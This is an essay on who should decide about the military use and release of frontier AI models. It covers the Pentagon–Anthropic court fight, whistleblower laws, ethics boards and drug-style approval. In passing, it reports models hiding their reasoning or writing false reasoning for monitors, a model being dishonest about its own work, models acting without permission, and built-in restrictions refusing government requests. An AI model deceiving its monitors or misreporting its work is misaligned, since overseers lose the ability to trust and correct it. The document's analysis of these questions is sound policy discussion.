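The Pentagon's best argument concerned legitimacy rather than expertise. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reported that the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called Anthropic's limits undemocratic in February. Michael argued that no single company should dictate policies that go beyond what Congress has passed. Hegseth was harsher in his post announcing the designation, which a forum copied as *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and dismissed its leaders as "unelected tech executives".

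Another complaint was practical. According to the online publication Pirate Wires, Michael told Anthropic that he couldn't foresee every exception that a department of three million people might need, and Anthropic wanted to judge any case outside its terms itself. An officer would understandably not want to depend on the judgement of a company in San Francisco during an attack.

Anthropic partly agreed. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that the company's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. In the court record, however, Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. The record also includes press reports that the company had raised concerns about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president,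 Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

Anthropic declined to supply a part for autonomous weapons, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor. The charge of being undemocratic would be fair if the company had tried to stop the United States from having such weapons. A printer who refuses to print a party's leaflets doesn't take away anyone's vote. The comparison is weaker if a country has only two or three printers and they all refuse, because their refusals then begin to work like a law. But the Pentagon had alternatives: it announced a deal with OpenAI on the day of Hegseth's post, and it already planned to put Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company, on classified networks.

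The appeal to Congress also helps the Pentagon less than Michael implied. If Congress had debated mass surveillance with AI and approved it, a company that refused to help would be setting its judgement against the legislature's. But Michael's rule allowed the Pentagon to do anything Congress had not forbidden, including things it had never debated. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds defence, said in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026) that vast majorities of Americans support both limits. Even if he is right, public support doesn't give Anthropic the authority to make rules for the country, though it makes it odd to call the company's refusal an affront to the people.

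### Where the case stands

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts have so far ruled differently on each. Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9, and Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On August 27 she set aside the designation under the narrower law. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

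On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, a broader one from 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law doesn't require a supplier to have a bad motive. Anthropic had said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic had said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected any mission. Both statements could be true if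 other restrictions blocked those requests.

The majority also wrote that the President and the secretary must determine "how best to balance the competing risks". This is hard to dispute as a statement about which branch of government runs the army, but it is less convincing as a reason to label a company that has openly declined some of the work. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deceit, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

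On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, since it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, only the broader of the two designations stands. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts the cost of the designation at billions of dollars in lost business. Neither court had to decide whether the company was right about autonomous weapons or surveillance.

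### The argument from a rival state

The Pentagon's memorandum also contains the common argument that holding back will let a rival country take the lead. In it, Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than using AI with "imperfect alignment". This is a judgement about inductive risk because, like the person who values the harm at 20 units, he decided which error would be worse. The memorandum gives no estimate of the size of either risk.

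Amodei shares much of the premise. He wrote that democracies must use AI to defeat their autocratic adversaries, and that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The two sides disagreed more about which methods are acceptable for winning the race than about the race itself.

The argument resembles Geoffrey Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have done the work, but it is stronger in one respect. Hinton's excuse implies only that refusing makes no difference, while this argument holds that refusing makes things worse because an enemy would do the work instead. Several things have to be true for the argument to justify a particular release, and most of them could be tested with evidence.

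One geopolitical claim is that holding back a model loses the country its lead. Researchers could test this by running the best American and Chinese models through the same tests every month and seeing whether the gap narrows after a pause. A six-week delay matters a good deal if the gap is two months, but hardly at all if it is two years. If Anthropic pauses while OpenAI and Google carry on, Anthropic may fall behind, but the United States may not.

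To justify release, the benefit to the country also has to come from the release itself. A developer could keep a dangerous model off the market and still supply it to the army. Publishing the weights would even help the rival, which could download them on the same day as everyone else. Competition with a rival state is therefore a better reason to build a powerful model, or to share it with an ally, than to release it to the public.

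The need to keep pace with foreign armies gives uneven support to the Pentagon's position on Anthropic's two limits. Surveillance of Americans at home does little to meet that need. Autonomous weapons could matter a great deal in a war if they work, but an army gains little by being the first to field unreliable ones. The Pentagon could test its position by recording every task that Claude refused, how much each refusal mattered, and whether a rival company's model did the task well. If those records showed that the limits had led to deaths or lost engagements, Anthropic's position would be much harder to defend.

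Finally, the rival has to be going ahead regardless of what anyone else does. Historically, this has been true of some rivals but not others. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and signed a treaty against them in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it too, but secretly expanded its programme. Anyone who had warned that a rival would exploit American restraint would have been right about the programme, though it is much less clear that the Soviet Union gained anything from it.

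Many of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project for that reason. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Rotblat heard this from a senior colleague and left before the end of the year. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. He could not have learned from his training as a physicist how far the Germans had got, so he relied on Allied intelligence for the fact that changed his mind. But he had known beforehand what fact would change it, and he was deciding only whether he would go on working on the bomb.

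## Can a researcher inside a company stop a release?

Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project did not stop the atomic bomb, but it would be absurd to blame him for that, since no single physicist could have stopped it. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can", meaning that people only have a duty to do what they are able to do. A code that required AI researchers to prevent dangerous releases would be unfair to a tester whose chief executive had overruled them, because it would blame the tester for the executive's decision. It would also be pointless, since hardly any researcher could obey it.

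But researchers who can't stop a release still have a duty to report a danger. Their other duties to the public depend on what else they can do, how likely it is to work and how much they would lose by doing it.

### The problem of many hands

It can be difficult even to work out who could have prevented a harm. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result.

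Suppose several hundred people build a model, and a criminal later uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The testers had seen the model get partway into similar networks, but they did not ask for further limits because they expected the company's filters to block criminals. The people who built the filters had made them fairly loose, since strict filters annoy honest customers and the testers had described the model's ability as moderate in their summary. The advisory group read two reassuring reports and recommended release, and the chief executive agreed. Each team relied on another to deal with the danger, and nobody was obviously reckless.

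Thompson preferred to judge people one by one, by what they had contributed, and to make allowances for ignorance and compulsion. The filter team has a partial excuse because it didn't know what the testers had seen, though the excuse is weaker if the team could have found out by asking. Thompson rejected simply blaming the person at the top or blaming everybody. The chief executive may have had no way of knowing about the gap between the two teams, and blaming everyone equally is too lenient on the person who did most to cause the harm.

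A company can prevent some of this by assigning roles in advance. If one person has the job of checking the filters against the full test results, the gap is less likely to occur, and if it does, everyone knows who should have prevented it. In later work, Thompson also stressed the responsibility of the people who design an organisation. In this example, they should have noticed that nobody was checking how the two teams' work fitted together.

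Under named sign-off, a tester signs for their own work, as an engineer does for one part of a large project. A tester who had to sign would probably have written down what they were assuming about the filters. But if the company can release the model without the signature, signing lets the company blame the tester without giving the tester any control over the release.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who knowingly join a common project share responsibility for what the group does, even if their own contribution made no difference. So even an engineer who only made the training run faster, and had nothing to do with testing or filters, has a good reason to care about how the company releases the model. But the argument is a poor guide to how much anyone should be punished, since the hundreds of people who took part had very different amounts of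 knowledge and influence.

### What employees told Axios

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by the news site Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that were very hard to contain in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

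Researchers and other employees told Axios they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but the two companies have thousands of staff, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The story is therefore better evidence of a serious dispute than of what most employees think. The fear about profit is also a prediction, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier is some evidence against it.

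An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when this meant giving something up.

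Anthropic's point is correct. The best evidence is the break-in at Hugging Face, which mainly involved a model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Keeping a model inside the company helps a good deal against misuse by criminals but much less against the model itself getting out of control, and it may make things worse if outsiders then have fewer chances to examine the model. Sometimes a researcher should object to the training run or to how staff use the model, rather than to the release.

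### Objecting inside, and refusing the work

Researchers can object internally without breaking confidentiality, and their objections reach the people who can act on them. This worked with GPT-6.1 Astra, but only because OpenAI's leaders agreed with the researchers.

An employee who objects to a release can also be fired soon afterwards. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues point out that proving such a firing was retaliation is almost impossible, and other employees may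 become more cautious whatever the real reason was.

Refusal puts more pressure on a company, particularly when many people refuse together. In 2018 Google was working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Nine engineers also refused to build a security feature that would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts, and managers postponed the feature. In June Google announced it would not renew the Maven contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

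Unlike most protests by AI staff, the one at Google clearly changed what the company did. Project Maven continued, though, because the Pentagon found other contractors. Google could also reverse the decision the protesters had won, and in February 2025 it removed its promise about weapons.

Refusal works only while the company needs the people who refuse. In 2018 Google could not easily have replaced thousands of skilled staff, but AI companies may come to need their researchers less. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that these companies are on the way to automating their own research. If AI agents can do most of the work on the next model, a researcher who refuses to do it will have much less influence.

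### Resigning in public

Huo's report was about Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they thought no rival would be as careful.

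Coxon feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company into accepting greater risks. He was not accusing Anthropic of hiding a fault in a particular model. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies and did not think it was currently cutting corners. A safety test can't confirm or refute his fear about competition, and no manager at Anthropic could have satisfied him by delaying one release. Huo reports that people like Coxon want governments to make all companies slow down, perhaps under something like an arms control treaty between the United States and China.

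His resignation had more effect in Washington than on either company's models, at least in public. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites sources who said the resignation was a large part of why three senators, two Republicans and a Democrat, were negotiating an AI safety bill. According to Fortune (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development. Politicians had other reasons to act, including the Hugging Face break-in, so it is hard to say how much difference Coxon's resignation made.

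Most resignations get less attention. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that in February one researcher left Anthropic, partly to write poetry, and another left OpenAI over ethical concerns. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reported that Zoë Hitzig also announced her resignation from OpenAI that week, in a New York Times essay.

A researcher who resigns also loses access to the evidence and any say over the next test. Two of Coxon's colleagues voiced similar concerns without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote publicly that Coxon was right, that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Their statements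 are arguably stronger evidence than Coxon's, because they ran the relevant research and could still lose their jobs.

### Open letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal. Sayidali and colleagues report that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on these agreements.

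The letter did not stop the release of a model, nor did its signatories ask for that. They wanted to make it safer to speak out, and they made some progress. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements helped convince lawmakers that AI workers needed new protection, which led to a bill in Congress.

Nolan reports that in July 2026 a much larger group of more than 1,300 employees of the leading developers, including senior researchers, called in writing for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. Partly in response, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated cases of models acting without permission. But those cases would probably have led to some kind of pause anyway. On August 28, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

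The most effective letter by AI staff concerned the dismissal of a chief executive rather than a dangerous release. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and he was back within five days. Employees can evidently overturn a developer's most important decision if almost all of them agree and have somewhere else to go. But OpenAI's employees also stood to lose money if the company collapsed. Employees who oppose a profitable release would be acting against their financial interest, so it would be much harder to get 700 of them to sign.

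### Telling a regulator or the press

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley pressed OpenAI about the agreements and introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

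The SEC could act on the complaint more easily than on a warning about a dangerous model, because it already had a rule against such agreements. Rule 21F-17 lets it punish a company for imposing one, even if nobody was silenced. The SEC has no comparable rule about how well a model must behave before release.

The press will listen to a wider range of complaints, and it helped Kokotajlo. But a reporter can't order a company to do anything. A tester who leaks details of how a model breaks into networks may also help people who want to break into them. The Axios sources avoided this danger by describing the problem in general terms, which also made their account harder to check.

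### California's law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than a set amount of computing power. Its whistleblower section, published by FindLaw, bars these developers from punishing certain employees for reporting particular dangers, or from making them sign agreements that prevent such reports.

The law is most useful when a company breaks its own rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and any employee may report a breach of the law to the government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that employees can report a company that departs from its framework or makes misleading statements about its risks. So if a chief executive skipped a promised safety review, any employee who reported it to the state's Attorney General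 would have legal protection.

SB 53 gives much less protection to somebody who reports a danger that breaks no law. Only employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents are eligible, and it isn't clear how many people that includes. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority to address the problem. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which means that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or certain crimes with no meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

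A tester who thought that a new model would attack hospitals by itself could therefore make a protected report if more than 50 casualties seemed likely. The report probably wouldn't be protected if the tester expected criminals to use the model for the same attack, however many patients were in danger, because a person would be directing it. A report about GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its own work would not have been protected unless the dishonesty threatened a disaster of that size. These distinctions make little sense from the tester's point of view. The threshold also depends on a number that nobody can calculate reliably, and a cautious employee who is unsure may keep quiet.

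SB 53 leaves out other people too. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Institute for Law & AI notes that outside evaluators aren't protected either, which is a serious gap now that OpenAI and Anthropic have invited them into their companies. The law also doesn't protect employees who warn a newspaper about a catastrophic risk.

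SB 53 gives useful protections to the people it does cover. A large developer must provide an anonymous channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass the reports to its directors every quarter. If an employee can show that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway, which makes retaliation easier to prove. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a business of this size, but the employee can also sue for damages.

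### The European rules

The European Union protects more kinds of whistleblowers. Its Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. In a guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch explain that the directive protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They need only have had reasonable grounds to believe that their report was true and described a breach. For example, an employee could report that a powerful model had inadequate protection against hackers.

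People may go first to either their employer or a public authority. They may also go to the press in some cases, such as when an authority has failed to act or when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. California's rule on catastrophic risk has no similar provision for going to the press.

But the directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law, and a release can be dangerous without breaking any. It also excludes some national security matters. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model, which matters given Anthropic's point about internal models. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and some have done so badly. The directive applies only if EU law governs the person's working relationship, so a tester in San Francisco on an American contract would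 normally have to rely on California's rules.

### The bills in Congress

No federal law specifically protected AI whistleblowers when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed the bills in August 2026. Grassley's bill had six sponsors from both parties, but LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed it in committee in June, more than a year after its introduction. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A draft called the Great American AI Act contained its own version of the protections.

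Grassley's bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken the law. It has no threshold of 50 casualties, so it would probably cover both testers who were worried about hospitals. The amendment would cover contractors too. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, an employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with twice their lost wages, and no employment contract could take these rights away.

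Sayidali and colleagues support the bills but identify three gaps. Unpaid outside testers would have no protection, and a company could still cut off their access when they found something inconvenient. The bills would make a silencing agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but would not punish a company for imposing one, as the SEC can. Employees often don't know that such an agreement is unenforceable, so it may still keep them silent. The bills also don't clearly forbid a company from taking back an employee's shares, as Kokotajlo was threatened with. Koch, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote the European guide and runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but all three gaps concern things that companies have done or could easily do.

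### Is there an authority to notify?

These laws permit AI researchers to report a danger, whereas NSPE's rule II.1.a requires an overruled engineer to report one. The engineer's duty is only to warn, so the objection about duties without power does not apply. An AI researcher could reasonably accept the same duty, but only if there were an appropriate authority to notify.

An authority can usually act when a company breaks the law, but in the United States almost none can act on a release that is dangerous but legal. The Institute for Law & AI finds that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in if nobody has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change what it does, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. An official who receives an accurate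 warning from a tester may be able to do no more than call the company.

The European Commission's AI Office is closer to the kind of authority the engineers' rule relies on. Under powers that took effect on August 2, it can demand documents, examine a model, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people who work with AI developers send the office documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions. A tester in San Francisco may also be able to use it, but anonymity would be their main protection.

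Whistleblowing may also be too slow to stop a release. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, whistleblowers should normally hear within three months what is being done about their report, or within six in exceptional cases. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days or weeks before its launch, and Thiokol's engineers had one night. An order issued three months later can still restrict a hosted model, but it is too late to restrict one whose weights have been released.

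## How could the decision be divided among ethicists, governments and the public?

Outsiders need a say before the launch if they are to have real influence over a release. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, agrees, at least in general terms, that companies shouldn't decide everything themselves. In November, Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei denied holding this view and said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). According to *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he also wanted society, governments, companies and individuals to share decisions about governing AI and automating work.

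Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objected that nobody had voted for what the AI companies are building, and that nobody would if given the chance. The second claim is a guess, and the first is a weaker objection than it seems, since nobody voted for the motor car either. But governments later licensed drivers and set standards for brakes. A democratic process for releasing an AI model would need some equivalent of those rules, and it isn't obvious what ethicists or ordinary citizens would do in that process.

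### Ethics review with money attached

People can easily ignore an ethicist's advice when they already have everything they need. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe a Stanford University scheme that avoids this problem by holding back funding.

American universities already had ethics boards, but these protect the people who take part in experiments. Under federal policy, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Such a board could check how a team treats the volunteers who help it build a face recognition system, but not how a dictator might use the system. The panel that runs Stanford's Ethics and Society Review does consider such misuse.

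Researchers who apply for a grant from a large AI institute at Stanford attach a statement of the harm their project could do to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also explain what they will do about it. The institute picks the proposals it wants to fund and sends them to a panel whose members come from departments such as philosophy, medicine, sociology and computer science. At least two members read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The whole panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some teams to respond. The institute doesn't release the money until the review is over.

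In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for responses from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones. One large project was building AI tutors. The panel pointed out that a tutor rewarded for keeping students enrolled might concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The team replied that solving this problem was one of the project's aims, and promised to work with experts in educational equity.

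The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals. Either its advice had made every project acceptable or the panel was easy to satisfy, and there is some evidence for both. When Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the small projects, 58% of those who replied said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. But 12 of the 35 didn't reply, and a few researchers had chosen this grant because of the review. One team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to spy on staff. The panel asked for specific protections in the design. It settled for a plan to protect the data and a promise to explain the privacy features in the team's papers, which wouldn't stop a company from building a version without those features.

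The institute also kept the final decision, so the panel could recommend against a grant but not refuse it. The panel had influence mainly because researchers had to deal with it before they got their money, when their plans were still easy to change.

An AI developer with its own money has no funder to impose such a review. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require one before granting some other resource, such as new staff. Computing time would probably work better at a company like OpenAI, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of it. Conference reviewers see the work only after it is finished. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), NeurIPS accepted several papers conditionally in 2021 and rejected one on ethical grounds, but a rejected author can still release a model online.

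### Can an ethics board block a release?

A company could also set up an ethics board to review each release. Schuett and colleagues compared ways to do this. A board made up of employees can more easily learn what is happening inside the company, but management can disband it and nobody has to obey it. An outside board can have a contract that obliges the company to follow its decisions, but the company could still go ahead with a release and accept the penalty for breaking it.

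Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to agree to an outside board with that much power. When they wrote in 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only one that could make binding decisions, and it ruled on Facebook and Instagram posts, not AI models. OpenAI said in September 2024 that a committee of its directors could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but this doesn't bring in anyone from outside the company.

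Advisory boards can fail quickly. In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders who would meet four times a year to advise it on AI. One was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her, mainly because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

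Excluding people with James's politics to avoid controversy would have weakened the council's claim to reflect public opinion, because many Americans share those politics. Google seems to have confused the job of giving expert advice on ethics with that of representing the public. Political balance was a poor reason to appoint anyone as an ethics expert, and eight people chosen by Google couldn't represent the public.

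Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board for three years. In June 2022, without consulting the board, it announced plans for Taser-armed drones for use in schools. Nine of the eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days. Resigning, which the members could do only once, probably had more effect than their advice would have had.

A veto for ethicists would be hard to justify, since expertise in moral reasoning doesn't give anyone the right to decide for everybody else. An ethics board would be more useful if its members could see the test results and publish their advice, and if the developer had to answer in writing. The developer could still reject the advice, but it couldn't quietly look for an ethicist who agreed with it.

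### What governments require before a release

Governments can make rules that bind every developer in their territory. So far, most of these rules make developers disclose risks rather than ask for permission.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when it trains a model with more than 10^25 calculations. It must also test the model, reduce its most serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks, normally before they put the model on the market. The office doesn't have to approve the report, but the Commission can now order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can therefore stop a release in Europe, though probably after the release has begun.

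California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but developers do not need its approval to release a model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting partly that it singled out the largest models whether or not their uses were risky.

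The US federal government requires less. In 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Federal scientists have tested some models before release, but only with the developer's agreement, and they can't block a release.

China comes closest to requiring permission. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, at least 90% of the answers in a test sample must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until the end of August,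 after getting official approval. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so a model that is good at breaking into computer networks could still pass.

### Drug approval as a model

Drug regulators can keep a product off the market, a power that most AI regulators lack. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law at the time let a company sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. Congress changed the law the next year, and companies now need the FDA's approval before they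 can sell a new drug.

A drug company pays for and runs the trials, but the FDA's scientists can reanalyse the data, and the agency decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The company's chemists have to report their results honestly, but they don't have to decide alone how many side effects the country should accept.

Critics usually object that doing the same for AI would take too long. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months, and the trials before it take years, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within a year. Delay also harms the people who would have benefited from the drug or the model. But testers can run a model thousands of times in a week, whereas they have to wait months to see whether a drug is safe throughout pregnancy. A regulator could also review only the most capable models, and let a few trusted customers use a hosted model during the review.

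A more awkward difference is that the FDA approves a drug for particular diseases, while a general AI model has no fixed list of uses. An AI regulator would have to approve a form of release instead. It might let a developer offer a model from its own servers, with identity checks on customers, but not publish the weights.

Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited researchers from leading developers and tested frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra. This is evidence against another objection from critics, that governments couldn't find qualified staff because AI companies pay much more. Reviewers also don't need to be able to build a model to evaluate it, just as an FDA reviewer can notice that a drug trial was too small without being able to invent the drug.

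The risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to dismiss. Fees from drug companies pay for roughly two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. In 2021 the agency approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, Aduhelm, although ten of its eleven outside advisers had voted against accepting the main trial as evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. Three advisers resigned, and a congressional investigation later criticised how closely the FDA had worked with the company. Still, a captured regulator is probably no worse than none, because without one the company makes the decision itself. The Aduhelm advisers had also voted in public, so people could at least see that something was wrong.

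Governments also have their own interests. A government that wants the strongest AI for its army is hardly a neutral judge of whether that AI is safe, and it may fear that reviews will let a rival country catch up. China's example weakens this fear a little, since its developers have produced some of the best open-weight models while having to register their services at home. Agreement between governments would weaken it further. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October that many of the ethical principles are already known, but that the institutions to apply them are missing, "particularly effective international institutions". According to Castro, Sam Altman had called for international oversight at the UN Security Council a month earlier.

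The Pope is right that AI has nothing like the inspectors who enforce the ban on chemical weapons, but he may be a little optimistic about the principles. Almost everyone agrees that AI should serve the common good, but they could still disagree about how much risk to accept for its benefits. An international body would have to settle that question and enforce the answer.

### Asilomar: scientists write the rules

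In the 1970s, Americans tried two different ways of deciding about recombinant DNA research. Biologists had paused the research in 1974 because some feared they might create a bacterium that spread cancer or an epidemic. In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on how to resume it. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs what happened.

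The biologists sorted experiments by how dangerous they might be and matched them with precautions, including secure laboratories and weakened organisms that couldn't survive outside. They knew more about DNA than anyone else, but not necessarily about epidemics. When one working group presented its proposals, Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked which members had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted rather sheepishly that they had too little experience. Under the engineers' competence clause, they should probably have had Anderson's help from the start.

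Science for the People, a left-wing group that included molecular biologists, sent the meeting an open letter demanding public participation, but the participants never formally discussed it. A panel of lawyers warned that the public and the government would insist on a say, and described how an injured person might sue. By Fredrickson's account, this mainly made the biologists more determined to show that scientists could finish the work themselves.

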